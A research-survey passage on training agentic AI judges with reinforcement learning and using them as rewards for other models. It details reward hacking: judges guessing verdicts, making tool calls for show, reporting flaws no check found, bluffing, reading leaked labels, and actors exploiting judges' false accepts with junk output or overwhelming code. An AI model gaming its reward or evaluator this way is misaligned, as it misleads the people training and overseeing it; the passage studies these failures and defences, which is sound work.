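Sin and colleagues trace this partly to the size of the rewards. In the puzzles where the choice of step matters, a step that reveals nothing lowers the reward by only 0.2 to 0.5, because it delays the teacher's plan by one turn, while answering too early lowers it by several points. In other puzzles, such as the cups, every new place to look is equally informative. When the researchers changed the rules so that the teacher rejected uninformative steps, the share of useful steps rose from 21.2% to 28.0% on the training puzzles but hardly changed on the other two sets.

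The agents also learned caution better than they learned to recognise when they were stuck. In Minesweeper, they often kept making moves that revealed nothing until they ran out of turns, and they answered in only 3% to 16% of games. A judge with this habit would keep opening folders long after the search had become hopeless.

Training judges with this method would require known rules. For a desktop run, the trainer would need to know how often each hidden state occurs with a given screen, and a single run's outcome label doesn't provide that. Trainers could perhaps plant faults at known rates in otherwise correct work, which would let them calculate the posterior, but the judge would then learn from artificial mistakes.

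## How can a judge cheat its own training reward?

A training reward can score only what the trainers can measure, such as the verdict, a tool call or a submitted piece of evidence. A judge hacks its reward when it raises that score without judging better. The judge doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever the judge did in high-scoring rollouts. The table groups these hacks by the part of the reward they exploit.

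| What the judge does | What it exploits | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from class balance or style | The reward for the verdict | Judges in training |
| Makes tool calls that don't affect the verdict | The reward for using tools | Research agents in training, plus one suggestive example from a judge |
| Reports findings that no check produced | Credit given without testing the finding | Research agents; inferred for judges |
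| Probes or abstains as insurance | Mild penalties for some outcomes | A judge whose prompt a model was rewriting; otherwise inferred |
| Reads a leaked label | The match between verdict and label | Other agents with access to files |
| Changes the work it is judging | A label computed after the judge has acted | Inferred from the reward |

### Right verdicts for worse reasons

The clearest cases of judges cheating come from rewards that depend only on the verdict. Deng and colleagues' judge nearly stopped running code while its reward rose, probably because it was rejecting almost everything. In OpenReward's training pairs, the style of the answers may reveal many of the labels.

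*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible form in text-only judges. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the trained VeriCUA.) One example asks for adverts of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths and chose the response that kept to the limit. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response, partly because its heading labelled the adverts "Under 100 Characters". A reward based only on the verdict would score the two judgments equally.

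Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3 models to predict which response human experts preferred. The judge had to list its reasons before its verdict, and another model counted how many of the experts' reasons appeared in the list. Training with a verdict-only reward lowered the share covered from 25.1% to 21.1%, and on creative writing from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The verdict reward alone could not show this decline, because it rose almost identically in a judge that was also rewarded for its reasons.

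That second judge's reward multiplies the verdict score by a score for the list of reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of reasons the experts gave, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. A wrong verdict earns nothing. If the experts gave four reasons and only the judge's first and third match, a correct verdict earns $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$.

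This raised coverage of the experts' reasons to 37.2%. The 30-billion-parameter model's verdicts also improved, from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench. But the method needs written reasons from experts, and a judge can still exploit the formula. An unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the reward, so a judge can add speculative complaints in case one matches. Wang and colleagues fix the length of the list when they test judges but not when they train them.

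### Tool calls made for show

A reward for tool use can encourage a judge to make calls that earn the reward but don't affect its judgment. OpenReward received a bonus for running the expected search, and in one example it gave the same reason for its preference before and after searching. The stronger evidence for this problem comes from research agents, which search to answer questions.

*Proof-of-Use* describes an agent trained with rewards only for correct formatting and correct answers. Given several search tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads pages. That could just be a poor choice of tools, so the researchers also tested this kind of agent more directly, by replacing the text that a tool returned with the single word "content". The agent often carried on as if the search had worked, writing in one case that it had "found the information".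 The paper describes this behaviour as typical but illustrates it with a single step.

One defence is to make the model cite its evidence. In *Proof-of-Use*, the agent must declare after each tool result whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will rely on. A valid declaration earns +1 and an invalid one −1. Google's *VeriCUA* applies a similar rule to a prompted judge, which must name the check that produced each finding. The software rejects any citation that matches no executed call, and it attaches the recorded output itself, so the judge cannot make up a result. The judge can still cite a real result that does not support its claim.

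### Findings that no check produced

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a judge to score mathematical proofs and rewards it for matching experts' scores. On a flawed proof, the judge can earn the full reward by giving the correct score while reporting flaws that don't exist. The paper treats this as a weakness of the reward and adds a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score.

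Later papers use the same idea in different ways. *R-Align* (2026) rewards the judge only if its verdict is correct and a second model accepts its analysis. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) scores how well a judge's analysis of a proof agrees with an expert's. *Judging the Justification* (2026) needs no expert explanation. It compares attempts that reached the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-supported one, so the judge can learn even when a verdict-only reward would give every attempt the same score.

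A meta-verifier is also a judge, so a model can learn to exploit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. In one system, the judge favoured explanations of contract problems that used certain keywords, and the rewriting model made the agent open every explanation with them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems. The system worked by rewriting prompts, but reinforcement learning would reward the same trick.

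Asking the judge for evidence that a program can check helps. *OmniVerifier-M1* compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the faulty part of an image. A program could measure how much such a box overlaps a marked fault, without relying on a model that the judge could persuade. ARBITER's failing inputs allow a more direct check, because a server runs them.

Even a reliable check cannot tell a bluff from an honest attempt that failed. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies this with logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and prove its answer. A valid proof earns 1, a valid refutation earns $r$, and claiming that the statement follows without a valid proof earns $b$. The last reward is there on purpose, to study when training produces bluffing. If the model can refute a false statement with probability $q$, bluffing has the higher expected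 reward when

$$b > rq.$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $r = 1$, a model that succeeds at fewer than one in five refutations earns more reward on average by bluffing. ARBITER's partial credit for harmless inputs creates a similar problem, because the judge receives the same credit however hard it searched.

### Probing and abstaining as insurance

During training, *VeriCUA* loses less reward for a wrong verdict if it has probed the machine, so it can gain from a useless probe when it is unsure. The available figures don't show that this incentive dominated its behavior. When the trained judge scored another model's attempts during that model's training, it tried to probe on 4.28% of them, compared with 5.70% for the same system without training.

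A judge can also abstain to avoid the risk of a wrong verdict. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns $s$. A judge that is right with probability $p$ then does better by abstaining whenever $p < s$. With $s = 0.7$, it would abstain whenever it was less than 70% sure, including in many cases it could have settled by looking further. *VeriCUA*'s training gives unresolved verdicts the lowest reward, which removes this incentive but encourages guessing.

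Wahi saw an accidental version in a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The model rewriting the judge's prompt replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, and the scoring software recorded a 3 for every rating without raising an error. Because 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier scores had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. A person later caught the mistake. Treating unreadable output as an error, as *VeriCUA*'s training reward does, would have prevented it.

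### Reading a leaked label

A judge with access to files may find the answer in them instead of working it out. Wahi observed this in contract-reviewing agents whose workspaces still contained results from earlier runs along with the expected answers. The agents scored 47 out of 47, compared with 32 in a clean sandbox. The sandbox also took away the agents' tools, so the leak may not explain the whole difference, but one agent wrote in its reasoning that it would copy the expected text. Across six sets of cases, runs with leaked answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

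These agents were not in training, but reinforcement learning could make the habit common very quickly. If one of eight rollouts found the label on a case that the other seven got wrong, GRPO would give that rollout an advantage of +2.65. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model with more reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero exploited flaws in the scoring at a substantially higher rate.

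The main defence is to prevent the judge from accessing the answers, as Deng and colleagues do with ARBITER, but this protects only against leaks the designers have thought of.

A faulty contract case exposed Wahi's leak. Its expected answer treated a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No honest review would report that, yet the agents "passed" the case. Wahi now plants such cases. The equivalent for a judge would be validation cases with deliberately wrong labels. Matching one wrong label would prove little, because a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" can do so by mistake. But an honest judge that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would match five wrong labels in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

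Labels can also leak through the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents prediction tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up a source's past values instead of learning to predict new ones. Across all the tasks, the agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. If most of the training programs for a problem had the same verdict, a judge could similarly memorise which problems usually have faulty programs. Deng and colleagues' validation set shares no problems with the training set, so this memorisation would not raise the judge's validation score.

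### Changing the work under judgment

If the trainers computed the label after the judge had finished, the judge could delete the actor's file, report that the task had failed and be right every time. The trained *VeriCUA* records the outcome before the probe touches the machine, so the judge can't make a wrong verdict right by damaging the work.

Recording the label first does not stop the probe from changing the evidence. The second round of probing starts from whatever state the first round left. If the probe saved an open document in the first round, the judge would find a saved file in the second and might credit the actor for it. The label would expose this mistake during training, but not when the judge supplies rewards for another model.

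The probe is instructed not to complete or repair the task, but its tools don't prevent it from doing either. Instructions alone seem to offer little protection. When Prasad and colleagues told agents to avoid shortcuts that would not generalise, the cheating rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Google's *VeriCUA* uses software to limit the judge to reading. It allows only a fixed list of reading commands and rejects arguments that could run other commands. It also takes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the stored data it plans to read, once before the checks and once after, and compares the two. On Android, it saves a snapshot of the phone so that several checks can start from the same state. Reading can still disturb a machine. For example, reading the clipboard changes the screen, so the system does that last. The digest covers only the data named in the plan, and a judge limited to reading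 cannot click through menus to find a setting that it has no command to read.

### What the training curves reveal

In Deng and colleagues' verdict-only run, training reward rose while validation accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that the judge learned something that doesn't carry over to new programs.

This comparison works only if the shortcut fails on the validation set. If Deng and colleagues' validation set had the same mix of labels as their training set, a judge that learned to reject everything would have become more accurate on it too. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of correct programs and a share $b$ of faulty ones, its balanced accuracy is

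$$\frac{a + (1-b)}{2},$$

which is 50% for any judge that always gives the same verdict, whatever the mix.

Tool use helps to narrow down the explanation:

| Training reward | Validation accuracy | Tool use | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady or rising | The judge is learning to investigate |
| Rises | Flat | Falling | The judge is guessing from a pattern in the training data |
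| Rises | Flat | Rising | The judge is making calls for the tool-use reward |
| Rises | Rises | Falling | The judge needs fewer checks, or the validation set shares the shortcut |

Small validation sets can give misleading results. Deng and colleagues' set has 400 programs, so an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a modest real improvement could be missed. Wahi's largest validation set has 19 cases. An optimised prompt raised the score on that set by 10.5 points, close to the 11.1-point gain on the training cases. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is a difference of only two cases.

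Validation accuracy also doesn't reveal the problem Wang and colleagues found, where their judge's verdicts stayed accurate while its reasons got worse. Detecting this requires measuring the reasons separately.

### Does the written reasoning show what decided the verdict?

A judge's reasoning can influence its verdict. Wahi reordered a code judge's output so that the explanation came before the rating, without changing the scoring guide. Exact agreement with the reference ratings rose from 23 to 28 of the 54 code repositories (42.6% to 51.9%). The difference is small, but it fits the idea that a judge that gives its rating first then uses the explanation to justify it.

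A judge's verdict may not depend on its reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, its verdicts sometimes contradicted those reasons. Reading the record of a run still catches some problems, since six of the seven agents in *BAITBENCH* usually showed awareness of the shortcut when they cheated. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47.1% of its cheating runs.

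A better test is to change the evidence and see how the agent responds. *Proof-of-Use* does this during training, using the probability $q$ that the agent calls a tool result helpful. If the agent found the result helpful, the software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the new probability $q'$. The reward is $q - q'$, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent found the result unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability. This second part would be risky for a judge, because it encourages the judge to trust a passage that may be false. Both parts measure whether the agent calls the evidence helpful, which need not determine its final answer.

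For a judge, the verdict itself is the thing to measure. In the letters case, the code showed that only letter A was entirely in capitals. An experimenter could change that output to say that only B was, let the judge continue, and see whether it switched to B. Verdicts also vary from one run to the next, so the useful quantity is

$$D = P(\text{switch} \mid \text{result altered}) - P(\text{switch} \mid \text{result unchanged}).$$

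A value near zero suggests the result did not matter. But a careful judge might notice the lower-case "remember" in letter B, distrust the altered output and run the check again, so the experimenter also has to look at what the judge does next. Blanking out the result instead tests whether the judge notices that it has no evidence. A good judge would repeat the check or say that it could not decide.

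A high value of $D$ shows only that the judge used the result, which it may have misread. A second change can test for misreading. Raising the count of O's in letter A from 58 to 61 should not affect the verdict, since both letters already pass the threshold of 40. A judge that switches its verdict is using the evidence, but it is comparing the two counts instead of checking whether each letter passes the threshold.

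## How well do trained judges work as rewards for other models?

A trained judge can choose among finished answers, guide revisions to them, or provide the reward for training another model. The last use is the hardest test of the judge, because the model being trained learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### Choosing among finished answers

Xu and colleagues had several models write multiple answers to each problem and used TIR-Judge to pick one. The problems covered competition mathematics, programming and instruction following. On average, TIR-Judge's picks beat both a majority vote and the picks of RRM, a text-only judge. It led RRM by 3.9 to 6.7 points on the mathematics and programming sets. Xu and colleagues leave training an actor on the judge's verdicts to future work.

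Deng and colleagues ran a similar test on programs. Two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, each wrote 64 programs per problem, and ARBITER reviewed every program separately. The researchers then picked one at random from the programs with the most acceptances. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct.

| Selection method | LiveCodeBench, 30B | OJBench, 30B | LiveCodeBench, 235B | OJBench, 235B |
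|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 66.2% | 28.9% | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| Ma and colleagues' trained judge | 73.7% | 34.9% | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| ARBITER, one review per program | 82.6% | 43.6% | 87.7% | 53.3% |
| ARBITER, eight reviews per program | 84.6% | 46.3% | 89.3% | 56.1% |
| Perfect selection | 86.3% | 50.0% | 92.6% | 62.1% |

Perfect selection picks a correct program whenever the pool contains one, so no judge can beat it. With eight reviews per program, ARBITER closes about four fifths of the gap between random and perfect selection on OJBench for the smaller model.

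The comparison with Ma and colleagues' judge, which looks for inputs that distinguish between programs, is loose because Deng and colleagues generated new pools of programs. But extra computation doesn't obviously explain ARBITER's lead. One round of reviews takes 64 investigations per problem, while Ma and colleagues' judge carried out 512, although the two kinds of investigation may differ in length.

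False accepts matter more when correct programs are rare. ARBITER accepted 88.8% of the smaller model's correct programs and 3.6% of its faulty ones. At those rates, if half of the 64 programs are correct, a randomly chosen accepted program has about a 96% chance of being correct. If only six are correct, the judge accepts about five correct programs and two faulty ones, and the chance falls to 72%.

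### Guiding repairs

Deng and colleagues also used ARBITER to help models repair their own programs. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B started from eight programs per USACO problem and revised each one up to eight times. Between revisions, they received either no feedback, the official verdict and score, or parts of ARBITER's review. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the 12 hardest problems, based on the best of up to eight official submissions.

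| Feedback | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| None | 28.5 | 16.6 |
| Official verdict and score | 35.5 | 17.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and failing input | 35.8 | 13.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 39.1 | 20.1 |
| All three parts of ARBITER's review | 38.3 | 19.3 |

The written diagnosis helped most, which is surprising because ARBITER's training rewarded failing inputs and never rewarded a diagnosis for being right. Trainers could check the failing input, but an explanation was apparently more useful to the repair model. That model also received the input only as a generator program, without the wrong output that the input would cause.

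Repair can give the judge several chances to accept a faulty version, because revision stops at the first version the judge accepts. ARBITER accepted 2.7% of Qwen's faulty versions and 9.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's. If GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight faulty versions in a row and the judge's errors were independent, ARBITER would accept at least one of them 56% of the time.

In a case study on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score was 385.46 out of 600 with ARBITER's feedback and 334.6 with official feedback. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12. Both setups stayed within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, but they used very different amounts of computation. Official feedback uses a submission each time, so the model started ten programs per problem and submitted each up to five times. ARBITER's reviews use no submissions, so the model could start 50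 programs for each part of a problem and revise them before submitting any.

The larger number of starting programs could account for some of the 51-point gap. The revisions clearly mattered too, since the ARBITER condition's expected score rose from 240.49 before revision to 356.91 after one round. A comparison with the same number of revisions made without feedback would show how much the reviews added.

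### Training an actor on VeriCUA's verdicts

*VeriCUA* directly tests a judge that learned to explore through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues froze the trained judge and used its verdicts as the only reward for an actor with 4 billion parameters. They trained the actor on 206 desktop tasks, each in a single application, using GRPO to compare eight attempts at each task. They then used the benchmark's own scripts to score the actor on those tasks and on 74 new ones that involve several applications. A task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded (Pass@4).

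| Source of the reward | Practised tasks solved (of 206) | New tasks solved (of 74) | Pass@4 on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 110 | 13 | 43.93% |
| ZeroGUI, a passive judge | 112 | 15 | 45.36% |
| VeriCUA before training | 113 | 15 | 45.71% |
| VeriCUA after training | 115 | 17 | 47.14% |

The actor trained with the final judge solved nine more tasks than it had before training, and four more than the actor trained with the untrained judge. Each reward had only one training run, so a difference of four tasks could be chance. The ability to explore did little by itself. The actor trained with the untrained judge, which could probe the machine, solved just one more task than the actor trained with ZeroGUI, which judged from screenshots.

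The experiment included no actor trained on the scripts' own verdicts, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain the judge delivered. Shi and colleagues made that comparison for their prompted Interactive Reward Agent, and the actor trained with it came within a point of the one trained on scripts. VeriCUA's judge also had an advantage it would not have in ordinary use. It was trained on 280 tasks from the same benchmark, apparently the same 280 used in this experiment, so it was probably rewarding attempts at tasks it had already practised judging.

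### How much did probing contribute?

While rewarding the actor, the trained judge tried to probe the machine on 4.28% of attempts, and 3.2% of those requests failed. Its verdicts matched the scripts' verdicts 81.4% of the time. Even if every successful probe corrected a wrong verdict, probing would account for only about 4 of those 81.4 percentage points. The untrained judge probed more often but matched the scripts less often (77.8%). The trained judge's advantage therefore probably came mostly from reading the recorded screenshots better.

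A few probes can still affect the actor's training, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If the probes were spread evenly, about 30% of the groups of eight would contain at least one, and a single corrected verdict changes every advantage in its group. Training another actor with probing switched off would show whether the probes made a difference.

Most of the trained judge's errors were false accepts, which an actor can exploit. The judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of attempts. At most 4.6% of attempts were false rejects and 0.4% were unresolved, so at least 13.6% were false accepts. The same calculation gives at least 10.3% for the untrained judge. Training made the judge reject fewer successful attempts, but we can't tell whether it also made the judge accept more failed ones, because both false-accept figures are lower bounds.

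### Which loopholes does an actor find?

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how actors come to exploit a judge's false accepts. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, working from text alone. Some of them accepted junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often the actor wrote each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. From these they calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of times per training step that it earns a reward:

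$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the actor's responses that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. If a pattern makes up 1% of responses and the judge accepts 75% of them, its exposure is 1.92. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

Actors began exploiting the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time they started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. They started with the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs. Testing a judge on its own can therefore miss how actors will exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was more accurate than its base model (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems actors exploited it in all three runs and the base model in one.

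The actor exploited the judge only on hard problems. It seldom solves these, so a trick the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group. The trick's advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

The researchers planted these tricks in the actors through fine-tuning because the untrained actor almost never wrote them (19 times in 174,760 responses). Actors without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

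*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes a loophole that an actor found on its own. A language model judged the content of the actor's actions as one of several checks. The actor learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept actions it should have rejected. Adding a general check on style stopped this.

A more accurate judge can at least delay the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to satisfy written criteria for medical and scientific answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, performance peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed more often with a panel of reference judges, performance was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credit that the stronger judge gave during training,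 but that share did not grow.

These language models judged what they were given without looking for more evidence. An agentic judge should be harder to fool with empty answers, because it can run a program's tests, which a lone "{" will not pass. Tan, Peng and colleagues offer some support for this in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents*. Their verifier, Argos, chooses scoring functions for each case to check the final answer, the reasoning, and whether the objects and actions the agent mentions are where it says they are. They found that without these checks during reinforcement learning, agents "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions".

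This defence works only when the judge investigates. VeriCUA judged about 96% of attempts without trying to probe, so an actor that learned to leave a convincing final screen would usually escape inspection.

Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest roughly how long a test must run before exploitation appears. Patterns took hold after being rewarded 234 to 804 times. VeriCUA's actor made 64 attempts per step. If it used a trick in 5% of them and the judge accepted the trick half the time, the trick would be rewarded 1.6 times per step. Reaching 234 to 804 rewards would then take about 150 to 500 steps, or fewer as the trick became more common. The settings listed for VeriCUA's actor training don't include the number of steps, so VeriCUA's results can't rule out exploitation in a longer run.

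### Why random errors do less harm

A judge that makes many random errors can be a safer reward than one that makes a few predictable errors. As with random errors in a judge's own training labels, random errors in 10% of its verdicts still leave correct answers with a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

Suppose another judge makes no mistakes except that it always accepts one trick, which the actor uses in 1% of its answers. This judge starts out about 99% accurate. But if the actor solves 20% of the problems it honestly attempts, an honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, while the trick earns 1 every time. Training therefore makes the trick more common until the judge is wrong about almost every answer.

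Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the reward, and corrupted some of the results. Their main experiment inverted every test result for some groups of attempts. Inverting 20% of the groups lowered the final score from 0.890 by less than one point, though the true loss could be almost three points. Inverting 30% lowered it by about two points, and inverting 40% or more lowered it substantially.

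Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is multiplied by $1-2p$, as is the gap between rewards under random label errors. The average update therefore still points in the right direction if $p$ is below one half.

However, inverting whole groups is a mild form of error, because a real judge usually misjudges only some attempts in a group. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual attempts 10% of the time, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Inverting whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891. When they replaced the tests with a passive judge that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They also drew the artificial errors afresh each time a problem came up, so the actor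 had no lasting mistake to learn.

### Blind spots that pass to the actor

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied lasting mistakes in 814 training runs. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The judges were passive, and most saw only the question and the answer.

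A judge's mistakes about individual answers hardly carry over to new questions. One artificial judge accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After an actor was trained on this judge's rewards, the judge accepted 83% to 85% of the actor's wrong answers to the training questions, because the actor had memorised which ones earned a reward. On new questions, the judge accepted 35% to 36% of the actor's wrong answers, which is the rate expected by chance.

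The judge's mistakes about a whole category did spread to other questions in that category. The training set included 12 questions about the capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B already answered correctly, and a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" for 98% of the other former capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. It still knew most of the capitals it had refused to give, since it answered 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

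To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the 12 verdicts on those capitals, using a judge that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The model refused to answer on 5% of the new former capitals when the judge accepted all 12 answers, and on 90% when it rejected them all. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, because the judges rejected the same answers.

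An agentic judge with a search tool could have looked up these capitals, but it can make other systematic errors. If a desktop judge consistently failed to find one application's settings, it might mark every run that changed them as incorrect. The actor would then get no reward for completing those tasks correctly, so it would not learn them.

### Does written feedback help?

A verdict shows the actor whether it succeeded but not what to change. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Agent-RRM to read an agent's record of its work, write a critique and give a score from 0 to 1. Agent-RRM learned from assessments written by GPT-OSS-120B, first by imitation and then through GRPO. The agents it judges use tools, but Agent-RRM relies on their records, so it is a passive judge.

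The actor's reward combines a check of the final answer with the judge's score:

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}$$

In the fullest version, the actor also makes a second attempt after reading the critique, and GRPO compares the first and second attempts together. The actor receives no critiques during testing.

| Feedback in training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 |
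|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 34.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% | 61.6% | 50.0% |
| Final answer and score | 36.9% | 45.3% | 41.0% | 72.8% | 53.3% |
| Final answer, score and critique | 43.7% | 46.2% | 43.0% | 76.8% | 60.0% |

Both kinds of feedback seem to help, although the gain from critiques on AIME 2024 is only two problems out of 30. The version with critiques also makes twice as many attempts per question, so some of its gain may come from the extra attempts. Giving the actor a second attempt without a critique would separate the two effects.

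The small weight on the judge's score offers less protection than it seems to. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, so it can never outscore a correct one. But when every attempt in a group is wrong, only the judge's score distinguishes them, and the weight of 0.3 makes no difference because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. So on the hardest problems, the actor learns from the judge alone. Fan and colleagues found that performance was steady with weights from 0.2 to 0.4 and declined slightly at 0.5.

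### Updating the judge as the actor changes

VeriCUA kept its judge frozen while the actor learned. The trained judge's agreement was 4.2 points higher than the untrained judge's in the first half of the actor's training and 3.2 points higher in the second, so some of the benefit of training the judge may fade as the actor's behaviour changes. Updating the judge on the actor's latest work could help. *RL Tango* updates its text-only judge this way, using known answers as labels.

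When labels are expensive, the trainers could check a sample of the work the judge accepts. If 5% of accepted attempts used the same trick, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The trainers would still have to recognise the trick, and the judge would have to learn to reject it without rejecting honest work that looks similar.

Closing one loophole may also delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern the actor had originally exploited. The actor then exploited a different one, starting only 10 and 20 training steps later than before.
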